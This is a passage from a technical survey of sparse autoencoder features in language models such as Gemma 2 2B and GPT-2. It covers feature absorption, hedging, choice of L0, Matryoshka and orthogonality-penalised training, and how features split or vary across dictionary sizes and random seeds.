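They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and report that any F1 threshold from 0.01 to 0.05, or any lead from 0.5 to 3.0, would work about as well. The "short" case is well above the thresholds, with a similarity of 0.12 and an effect above 6.

The absorption rate is probably too low. A token doesn't count as absorption if two features together supply the missing direction and neither contributes clearly more than the other. It also doesn't count if the main feature is still slightly active, as in partial absorption.

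The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Around layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word's position to the position where it will write the answer. After that, ablating a feature at the word's position has almost no effect on the answer, whether or not the feature has absorbed anything. Chanin and colleagues believe that absorption continues in the later layers, but they can't confirm it with this method.

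*SAEBench* avoids the problem by replacing the ablation with a geometric test. With $u$ as the probe direction, feature $j$ supplies the share

$$\frac{f_j(x)\,(d_j \cdot u)}{x \cdot u}$$

of what the probe reads from the activation vector. If the main features are off and another feature supplies at least 40%, the token counts as absorbed. This test works at every layer and can add up the contributions of several absorbing features. It also produces what *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes as an absorption fraction, which covers main features that are on but weaker than they should be. The disadvantage is that a feature can pass the test even if the model never uses the direction it supplies.

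### Precision, recall and L0

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including ones they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate was higher in SAEs with a lower L0 and in those with more features. *SAEBench* reports the same two trends for Gemma 2 2B across seven SAE designs, though absorption rose only slightly with the number of features in one design, which learns features at several levels of detail.

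The most detailed figures come from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They tested 36 of the *SAEBench* SAEs on nearly 169,000 tokens, all those in Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary that contain only English letters. In TopK SAEs with 65 thousand features and an L0 of 20 to 40, features other than the main ones absorbed 22 to 32% of the tokens that the probe classified correctly. No TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more had an absorption rate above 2.4%.

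The absorption rate of ReLU SAEs never exceeded 7.8%, but a low rate isn't necessarily a good sign. Those with an L0 below about 50 had low rates because they had barely learned the concept. Their main features were on for only 9 to 70% of a letter's tokens, and no other feature supplied the letter on the rest.

Raising L0 to fix absorption lowers precision. The figures below are averages over the 26 letters for three TopK SAEs with 65 thousand features. A "narrower feature" is any feature, other than the main features, for which at least half of the active tokens belong to the letter.

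| L0 | Precision of the main feature | F1 of the main feature | How often the main feature is on when a narrower one is | Share of the letter's tokens where only a narrower feature is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| 640 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

At an L0 of 640, the main feature fires on almost every token that a narrower feature fires on. But it also fires on at least half the tokens for each of about nine different letters, so it no longer indicates which letter a word starts with.

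Chanin and colleagues found the same trade-off in Gemma Scope, where features had high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. The best F1 scores came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but no SAE's features matched the linear probes. The best L0 also varied by letter, from the lowest available for rare letters such as Z to around 30 to 50 for others. Because an SAE has only one L0, any setting will be too high or too low for some of its features.

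Absorption also occurs with concepts less unusual than spelling. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to ten families of words in ordinary text, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals. It compares several SAE designs on GPT-2, each with 24,576 features. Full absorption of these families ranged from 21 to 30% in TopK SAEs and in BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active features instead of the number on each token. A broader score that includes partial absorption ranged from 49 to 66%.

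These GPT-2 figures don't follow the trend in Gemma. Raising L0 from 60 to 240 slightly lowered full absorption of the word families but raised the broader score. For first letters, full absorption in BatchTopK SAEs rose from 15% to 28%. Absorption didn't rise steadily with dictionary size either. The results vary a lot between training runs (in one setting the standard deviation was 14 percentage points), and GPT-2 is a much older and smaller model. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a higher L0 always means less absorption.

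The high rates for word families may also have a different cause. If an SAE has a feature for each of several countries but none for countries in general, the test would select a few of the country features as the "main" ones and could count the other countries as absorbed, even though the SAE never learned a general feature that should fire on all of them.

### Overlapping concepts and other misses

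In the toy model, the child concept always occurs with the parent. Absorption in real SAEs doesn't need such a strict hierarchy. In one TopK SAE with 4 thousand features, Zhang and colleagues found a main feature for tokens that start with S, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.77. It missed 682 of the S tokens in the test set. Other features had absorbed 486 of these, and a single feature accounted for 306. That feature is active on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, so it was on for "isStatic" and "RestController" as well as "stasis" and "stal". Only 56% of the tokens it is active on start with S.

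Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption occurs between concepts that partly overlap, with neither containing the other. As evidence, they report that none of the 7,067 absorbing features they counted shared as many as 70% of its active tokens with the main feature. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because absorption itself stops the main feature from firing on shared tokens, which lowers the measured overlap. In the SAEs with the most absorption, about half of the absorbing features' active tokens don't start with the main feature's letter, which is stronger evidence. If partial overlap is enough, absorption could affect many more pairs of concepts than those where one implies the other.

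Correcting a feature by hand is also hard because so many other features absorb its tokens. In a TopK SAE with 65 thousand features and an L0 of 40, a typical letter had about 79 absorbing features, many of them for a single word and its translations (such as "love", "Liebe" and "amor"). It took 26 absorbing features to account for half of the absorbed tokens.

Lowering the threshold for the main feature wouldn't help much either. In TopK SAEs, the main feature's reading was usually positive even on tokens where only a narrower feature was on (85 to 96% of such tokens with $k = 20$, compared with 2 to 12% for a random feature). So the reading still carries some information about the letter when the feature is off. But with $k$ at 80 or more, the main feature typically ranked between 500th and 2,900th, so turning it back on would mean turning on hundreds of other features too.

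Absorption explains only some of the misses. For each letter, Zhang and colleagues also picked the most selective feature that was on for at least 70% of that letter's tokens. Across all 36 SAEs, other features had absorbed only 19% of the tokens that these features missed. Some misses occur because the language model, Gemma, encodes the first letter only weakly. For example, the features for B and M often missed Indonesian verbs with the prefixes "ber-" and "meN-". Even among the verbs that the probe got right, other features had absorbed just 1 of 84 for B and 6 of 243 for M.

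Other errors may come from the label. The feature that Zhang and colleagues picked for a letter had both good coverage of the letter and a precision of at least 0.7 in only 5% of cases. In 55% of cases, the feature was active on nearly all tokens starting with the letter (median recall 0.97), but it was active on 2.7 times as many tokens as start with the letter. The extra tokens tended to have the letter second or soon after, or at the start of a later part, like "getBean" and "listBox" for B. A label such as "B near the start" would fit these features better than "starts with B", though not exactly. Whether an activation counts as an error therefore depends partly on which human concept one compares the feature with.

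### Sensitivity without a chosen concept

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test whether a feature activates on new text that resembles text already known to activate it, without choosing a concept in advance. For each feature, they collect 15 short passages that activate it: ten with the strongest activations and five sampled in proportion to activation. They show these to a language model, with the activating tokens marked but no label for the feature, and ask for ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. Leaving out the label keeps a poor label from lowering the score.

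The main test used a Gemma Scope SAE with 1 million features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well on sensitivity. This supports the switch picture because it shows that they respond to a general pattern and not just to the passages where researchers found them. But some features that looked easy to interpret scored badly. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 in an automated test, 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 were active on a fifth or fewer. Sensitivity and label score were weakly correlated, at 0.24.

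Tian and colleagues checked whether poor generated passages could explain these low scores by having people compare passages with a feature's known examples, without knowing where each passage came from. The raters judged 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Only one of the 62 failed passages seemed unrelated. So in most cases the feature had failed to activate on text that a person would expect to activate it. A few of the lowest scores may still be artefacts. Eight features with good labels scored zero, and for three of them the generated passages often began with the target word, which left no earlier context for the feature to respond to.

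The test is good at finding features that miss many cases, but not those that miss only a few. A feature that misses 5% of cases would still be active on all ten new passages about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). A language model asked to imitate a feature's examples may also rarely produce the words on which the feature fails. A feature like 6510 could therefore get a perfect score even if it never activates on the word "short".

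Larger dictionaries did worse on this test too. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65 thousand features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with 1 million. It was somewhat higher in SAEs with a higher L0, consistent with the absorption results in Gemma. Both patterns remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features are active. Sensitivity also fell with dictionary size in all seven SAE designs they took from *SAEBench*.

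These averages exclude features with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and features that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. The second filter removed 51% of the remaining features in the SAEs with 65 thousand features and 79% in those with 1 million. Scores still declined with SAE size when Tian and colleagues made this filter stricter or looser, but the scores provide little evidence about rare features or those that depend on a long stretch of earlier text.

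## Can different training stop features from missing their concept?

Because absorption lowers the training loss, researchers have tried changing the objective to penalize it. The most successful change cuts measured absorption by about 90%, but it also makes general features include parts of related concepts.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features in a fixed order and required the first few thousand to reconstruct the activations without help from the rest. (The name refers to Russian nesting dolls.) In their main experiment, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each training step works as follows:

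1. The encoder computes activations for all 65,536 features, and the BatchTopK rule keeps the strongest ones.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activation vector five times, using the first 2,048 features, then the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and finally all of them.
3. The loss adds up the five squared errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2, \qquad \hat{x}_m = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

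The first 2,048 features are used in all five reconstructions, so training pushes them towards widely useful concepts. The last group is used in only one, so it can specialise.

The toy data from the absorption derivation show why this protects general features. The parent concept $p$ occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with the child $c$ in 5%. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the parent feature, and the full dictionary contains both. On $p + c$, the inner dictionary's squared error is 1 if the parent feature fires and 2 if it stays off, because nothing is reconstructed. Absorption therefore adds $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$ to the average inner error. It also removes 0.05 active features per input, which lowers the sparsity penalty by $0.05\lambda$ if the penalty applies once, to the full dictionary. Absorption reduces the total loss at any positive $\lambda$ in an ordinary SAE, but here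 it does so only when $\lambda$ is above 1, where giving a concept of strength 1 its own feature no longer reduces the loss.

On real activations at an L0 of 40, the *SAEBench* absorption score was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE of the same size. On average, the Matryoshka SAE needed one feature per first letter and the BatchTopK SAE needed three. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 1,000 features had a feature for female words that stayed off on "Lily" because another feature responded to that name instead. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had a feature for female words that turned on for "Lily", as well as a separate feature for the name.

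The drawbacks were modest. At the same L0, the reconstructions explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and training took about 50% longer. At higher L0 values, the language model predicted text about equally well from either kind of reconstruction.

However, the nested loss only protects a feature from being absorbed by features in later groups. If a parent and its child are both in the last group, they affect only the final reconstruction, and training favors absorption as much as it does without the nested loss. That group has 34,816 features, more than half the dictionary. First letters are very general concepts, so we probably can't learn much from tests on them about absorption among these narrower features.

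### Keeping directions apart

Absorption makes the decoder directions of the specific and the general feature more alike than they should be. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise this similarity directly. For each feature, they find the largest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any other, square it, and average over all $M$ features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{orth} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(\max_{j \neq i}\,\cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

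They add this to a BatchTopK SAE's loss with a weight of 0.25. Comparing every pair of 65,536 features would be too slow, so each step splits the features at random into eight chunks and compares only features in the same chunk.

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 70, the penalty lowered absorption by 65%. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs at layer 20 of two models:

| SAE (L0 of 70) | Gemma 2 2B: variance explained | Gemma 2 2B: absorption | Llama 3 8B: variance explained | Llama 3 8B: absorption |
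|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.784 | 0.371 | 0.704 | 0.490 |
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.220 | 0.769 | 0.148 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.095 | 0.762 | 0.070 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.015 | 0.722 | 0.022 |

OrtSAE removes a little over half of BatchTopK's absorption and reconstructs almost as well. Matryoshka training removes most of the absorption but explains three to five percentage points less variance.

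One possible reason for the difference is that absorption can occur between features that aren't very similar. In the toy example, the absorbing direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ has a cosine of 0.71 with $p$, which the penalty would easily detect. But the "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe direction, and the "starts with S" feature had a cosine of roughly 0.6 with it. If the two features overlap only along that direction, the cosine between them is about 0.07. That is below the average similarity between an OrtSAE feature and its nearest neighbour (0.11 in both models), so the penalty would hardly affect it.

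The penalty also doesn't distinguish directions that are similar because of absorption from those that are similar because the model represents related concepts in similar ways. *C²R* (2026) proposes a penalty that depends on the activation strengths of similar features, partly to avoid destroying rare features, and reports that adding it to OrtSAE improves results further. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) instead changes the data by replacing random tokens with a mask during training. This breaks up the co-occurrences that absorption depends on, and it lowered absorption in both models tested.

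### Building in a hierarchy

A more direct approach prevents a specific feature from firing unless its general feature also fires. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each feature either a parent or a place at the top of the tree, and sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is off. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the upper levels must also reconstruct the activations without the lower ones. During training, the method periodically moves children that never fire to parents that need more children.

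Cao and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 features on GPT-2 small. In the four-level version with an L0 of 80, the top level has only 1,536 features but contains 56 of the 80 active ones, so each top-level feature is on for about 3.6% of tokens on average. Tree SAEs scored about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and reconstructed the activations better. They also had more features that never fire, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid structure.

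Making a parent fire whenever its child does isn't enough to make the parent meaningful. In one Tree SAE, a feature for time words such as "today" and "morning" was on whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was on, but only weakly and for no apparent reason. The time feature counts as a perfect parent of the political one if the only test is which features are on. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's decoder direction to align with a probe for the child's concept. Some pairs in their trees still fail this requirement.

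A tree is also limited because each feature gets only one parent. The word "short" starts with S and is also an adjective. If the feature for "short" sits below "adjective", the tree doesn't stop it from absorbing "starts with S".

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

According to *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso), an SAE with too few features for the concepts it needs to represent can mix correlated concepts. If only one of two correlated concepts has a feature, that feature takes on some of the other, because this lowers the average reconstruction error.

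The same two concepts illustrate this, now with an SAE that has only one feature and no biases. Let its direction be $d = \cos\theta\,p + \sin\theta\,c$, so that $\theta = 0$ represents the parent alone. The best activation for an input $x$ is $d \cdot x$, which leaves a squared error of $\|x\|^2 - (d \cdot x)^2$. Averaged over the inputs, this is

$$E(\theta) = 0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

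The error is 0.050 at $\theta = 0$ and falls to a minimum of 0.038 at $\tan 2\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}$, or $\theta \approx 13°$, where the direction is about $0.97p + 0.23c$. This agrees with the experiment in *Feature Hedging*, where the trained feature contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent.

The resulting feature still fires exactly when the parent concept is present, so its recall is perfect. But clamping it on also adds some of the child concept. Ablating it on $p + c$ removes 1.17 of the parent, which is more than the input contained, and 0.28 of the child. Hedging can therefore distort the effect of an intervention even when the feature fires on exactly the right inputs.

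Stronger sparsity doesn't help here because the child never occurs without the parent, so adding some of $c$ to the encoder doesn't make the feature fire more often. Sparsity also doesn't stop the feature from picking up a negative amount of the second concept when the two tend to exclude each other. Adding a second feature removes the problem if the concepts are merely correlated, but leads to absorption if one implies the other.

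Matryoshka SAEs, a remedy for absorption, can make hedging worse because their inner dictionaries are deliberately narrow. In the two-concept example, suppose the inner dictionary has one feature and the full dictionary adds a second that fires only when the child is present. The inputs where $p$ occurs alone now count twice, so the total error is $0.40\sin^2\theta + 0.05(1 - \sin 2\theta)$. The error is smallest at $\theta \approx 7°$, where the parent feature contains about an eighth as much $c$ as $p$. The parent feature no longer misses its concept, but its direction is wrong even though the full dictionary has a feature for each concept.

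Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measured hedging in language models by adding 64 new features to a trained SAE and continuing to train it. If the old features had been hedging, their decoder directions should shift along those of the new features by more than chance. The shift exceeded chance at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536, and was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 or fewer features. Widening the dictionary therefore reduces hedging, and *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* predicts that larger SAEs recover a growing set of stable features. But in most designs, widening the dictionary also increases absorption.

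Since absorption subtracts some of the child from the parent's encoder and hedging adds some, the two can partly cancel. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the inner reconstructions less weight in the Matryoshka loss. With three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level produced nearly perfect features. When some children were more common than others, no single weight worked for all of them, and the best compromise left slight hedging of the most common child and slight absorption of the rarest. On Gemma 2 2B, weighting each level about 0.75 times as much as the next larger level improved several *SAEBench* scores over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs, and absorption stayed low.

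### Choosing L0

The same kind of mixing occurs when the dictionary is large enough but too few features are allowed to fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from five concepts, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. One concept was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, even an SAE that started from the correct solution moved away from it, and the features for the other four concepts each took on some of the first. When the correlations were negative, those features took on a negative amount of the first concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a feature for French poetry in a language model might come to contain a meaningless "minus Harry Potter".

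A larger experiment had 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE mixed concepts in every feature, but its squared error was lower (2.73) than that of an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0 (4.88). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that below the true L0, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error. A researcher who chose between these two SAEs by reconstruction would therefore pick the wrong one. For the same reason, a Matryoshka SAE's slightly worse reconstruction isn't good evidence that its features are worse.

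Setting L0 too high, at 18, also made some features mix concepts, but many remained correct. Lowering L0 from a high value to 11 during training recovered the right features, but raising it from 2 did not.

For language models, the true L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average similarity between decoder directions, which rises when features share pieces of the same concepts. In SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers built on a few SAE features also worked best at an L0 near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. But in one case the similarity was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low.

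An L0 of 200 is above the range of 25 to 100 where single features had their best F1 scores in the first-letter results, but the two tests measured different things. At layer 12, for example, the classifiers could combine 16 features, so one feature's misses or false alarms mattered less. The best L0 for a set of features need not be the best for using one of them as a switch. There may also be no single correct L0, since at 750 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some Gemma features had become cleaner while others had become more mixed.

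The penalty can also be high enough to remove the specific features altogether. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider $k$ related concepts that are present together, each consisting of a shared direction plus its own part of size $\alpha$. Representing them separately costs $k\lambda$. Using only the shared direction costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$, which is cheaper when

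$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

They call this absorption too, but here the general feature survives and the specific ones disappear.

### Tests with known concepts

Nobody has a list of the concepts in a real language model, so a low absorption score can't show that an SAE has found the right ones. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions. Most of the concepts belong to hierarchies, some are correlated, and an average of 34 are present in each activation. Every concept is a fixed direction, as the linear representation hypothesis assumes, so these data should suit SAEs better than real activations do.

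Matryoshka SAEs did best of five SAE designs, each trained with 4,096 features, when every feature was compared with the concept closest to its decoder direction. Their average F1 was about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels reached an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts, so the information was available in the activations. As before, raising L0 improved recall and lowered precision. The design with the best reconstruction, which picks features one at a time and subtracts each before choosing the next, was poor at recovering the concepts. Making the concepts vary more in strength lowered F1 in every design, because weak occurrences became hard to distinguish from interference.

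These SAEs had only a quarter as many features as there were concepts, which makes some hedging almost unavoidable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect SAEs for language models to be too narrow as well. As a result, the benchmark can't show whether a large enough SAE would succeed. In the experiment with 50 concepts, all at right angles to each other, an SAE of the right size and L0 recovered every one. Sparse coding can therefore find the correct features in favourable conditions, but nobody knows the right size or L0 for a language model.

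Even with the correct number of features and the correct L0, an SAE may not learn the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of SAEs that had both, using 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions and an L0 of 20. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data. The concepts were unusually crowded. If all are equally strong, random overlap with the other 19 active ones adds noise of about 0.44 to a reading that should be 1, roughly twice the figure for *SynthSAEBench*. The failure may therefore be more informative about heavy interference than about language models, but it shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input well with almost entirely wrong features.

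Matryoshka SAEs have the strongest results against absorption so far, but even on artificial data built to suit SAEs their features are less accurate than supervised probes. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nothing in the nested loss makes the same features reappear in another training run or at another L0.

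## Do features divide or change when the dictionary changes?

A feature that behaves like a switch should also be stable, so another SAE trained on the same activations should learn it too. Estimates range from 30% to 94% for the share of features that recur when only the random initialization changes. Some researchers conclude that an SAE gives one of many possible ways to divide up a model's activations, while others conclude that SAEs are gradually uncovering a fixed set of basic concepts.

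### How one feature becomes many

Bricken and colleagues observed feature splitting when they trained SAEs of increasing size on their one-layer transformer. The smallest, with 512 features, had a single feature that seemed to be active on all base64 text, which encodes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. An SAE with 4,096 features had three base64 features, none of which was active on all such text, and one with 16,384 had many more.

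One of the three features responds mostly to letters and another to digits. The third responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. It seemed to follow no rule until Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responds to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces.

The narrower features also differ in their effects. The feature for digits makes another digit less likely to come next, because the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) usually joins neighbouring digits into one token. A broad feature for "the" in mathematical writing makes general words such as "denominator" more likely to come next, while a narrower one for machine learning does the same for "dataset" and "classifier". In these cases, splitting revealed distinctions that affect the model's predictions.

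Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters with similar directions. A smaller dictionary would summarize this set with one feature per cluster. They therefore don't treat splitting as a defect, and the exact number of features matters less than one might expect. But features don't form a simple family tree across dictionaries, because they can merge as well as split from one dictionary to the next.

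Templeton and colleagues also saw features divide in Claude 3 Sonnet, where one San Francisco feature became two and then eleven as the dictionary grew from 1 million to 34 million features. The larger SAEs also had earthquake features with no similar feature in the smallest. Whether a concept had its own feature depended on how often it occurred in the training data. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of features that ever fire, so a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion such features for an even chance of its own feature.

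Because features split, a label like "the base64 feature" is clear only if one also names the SAE. Turning off base64 takes one edit in the smallest SAE and at least three in the next. Splitting also reveals little about how the network itself organises concepts. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies". If so, splitting isn't evidence that the network lacks hierarchies.

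### Moving features between dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues' conjecture implies that larger SAEs should approach the ideal set. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by asking whether SAE features are canonical, which they define as unique, complete and atomic (impossible to divide further).

In their first method, stitching, Leask and colleagues take a feature from a larger SAE and add its contribution to a smaller SAE's reconstruction. If the error falls, they call the feature "novel" because it supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, they call it a "reconstruction" feature because the stitched SAE now represents the same information twice.

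Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers used a shortcut: they compared the decoder direction of each feature in the larger SAE with the most similar one in the smaller SAE, and counted the feature as novel if the cosine similarity was below a threshold. The threshold was 0.7 for eight GPT-2 small SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, and 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs.

For example, the GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features has a feature for the phrase "make sure", but the closest directions in the SAE with 768 features have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's squared error averages 3.29 where the "make sure" feature is active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error also rises there, but only half as much. Of the larger SAE's 1,536 features, 657 were novel, and adding all of them to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The smaller SAE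 had therefore missed some concepts entirely, as well as representing others too coarsely.

Before adding reconstruction features from a larger SAE, Leask and colleagues had to remove similar features from the smaller SAE. They grouped features with similar directions and swapped each group as a whole. By adding novel features and then swapping groups, they could move step by step from the SAE with 768 features to one with 12,288. The swaps almost always lowered L0, so the larger SAEs represented much the same information with fewer active features.

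Some reconstruction features were similar to several features in the smaller SAE. Splitting can't explain this, because a feature that splits should have a single predecessor. Leask and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE had combined several concepts into one feature.

### Nine features in place of six

They illustrate the reason with coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes as six vectors of length one, all at right angles to each other, and every input is the sum of one colour and one shape, such as "blue" plus "square". An SAE with six features can give each colour and each shape its own feature. Two features are then active on every input, each with an activation of 1.

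An SAE with nine features can instead have one for each combination of colour and shape. The "blue square" direction is (blue + square)/√2, and an activation of √2 reconstructs the input exactly. Only one feature is active, so L0 falls from 2 to 1, and the L1 penalty falls from 2 to about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so the difference is in sparsity, and any sparsity penalty is lower with the nine combined features.

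The change can also happen gradually. If all combinations are equally common, adding only "blue square" to the six basic features lowers the average L0 to 17/9, or about 1.89. "Blue" and "square" then stay off on blue squares, as in absorption, even though neither concept implies the other.

With nine combined features, the dictionary no longer has a switch for blue alone. Ablating "blue square" removes both the colour and the square, and clamping it on adds both. Tests of labels would not reveal this problem, because each feature has an accurate label and is on exactly when its combination is present.

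### Dividing a feature into parts

If larger SAEs combine concepts, we should be able to separate them again. Leask and colleagues trained an SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of another SAE. It represents each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 SAE as a sum of about four "meta-features" from a set of 2,304.

The Albert Einstein feature, for instance, combined meta-features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The rugby feature combined meta-features for sports, words starting with R, and Ireland. To test the decompositions more widely, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's meta-features and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

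The meta-features also resembled the features of ordinary SAEs of about the same size. Replacing each meta-feature's direction with its closest match from such an SAE and retraining the encoder made the decompositions only slightly worse. So the large SAE's features share much of their content with a small SAE's features.

This is good evidence that the features aren't independent, but weaker evidence that they are mere combinations. The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The four wrong answers in the quiz were random features, which are easy to reject. Directions can also overlap because their concepts have similar effects on the model's later computation, as Bricken and colleagues suggested for their clusters.

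Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't identify canonical units or the right dictionary size, and that they didn't study very large SAEs. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. On eight classification datasets, the accuracy of the best single feature had no consistent relationship with dictionary size.

### Changing only the random seed

Training an SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in this seed. They matched the features in one SAE one-to-one with those in the other to maximize average similarity. They did this once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine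 similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87 in a detection test, but the feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label. On average, features found in more of the SAEs had better label scores. The overlap rose with longer training but fell with a larger dictionary or a larger $k$. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause, because raising $k$ usually reduces absorption.

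*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how SAE features vary with the random seed. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature, they measured the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a similar decoder direction. The average was about 75%. About half of the features recurred in at least 95% of the SAEs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. More training reduced this 10% only to about 8%.

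Removing unstable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower frequency. The labels of unstable features also mentioned word fragments more often (39%, compared with 11% for stable features). These results favour the switch picture, because the features with the largest effects mostly recur.

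Unstable features have some structure in common, so they aren't just noise. Together, their directions occupy a region with fewer dimensions than the stable ones do, and this region is much the same in every SAE. If several concepts lie in one plane, for example, many different sets of directions can describe that plane about equally well, and the seed may determine which set an SAE learns. In such cases the region is real, but no individual feature in it is a natural unit. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known directions, 20 of them confined to a plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a feature for one of the 20 in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time.

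Few features recurred across SAEs trained separately on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. The features' labels could still score well, so a good label score isn't evidence that a feature would appear in another training run.

Stability also depends on the SAE's design. In the same study, only 0.3% of a ReLU SAE's features were unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance, while a TopK SAE with a similar L0 explained 89%. *Aligned Training* (2026) improves stability for both designs by limiting how far the encoder can differ from the decoder. It also attributes the apparent stability of another design, archetypal SAEs, to a shared starting point. Similarities among the Gemma Scope SAEs may have the same cause, since Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that they all started from the same seed.

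### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that this variation is compatible with a fixed set of basic features, which they call atoms. Their postulate is a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

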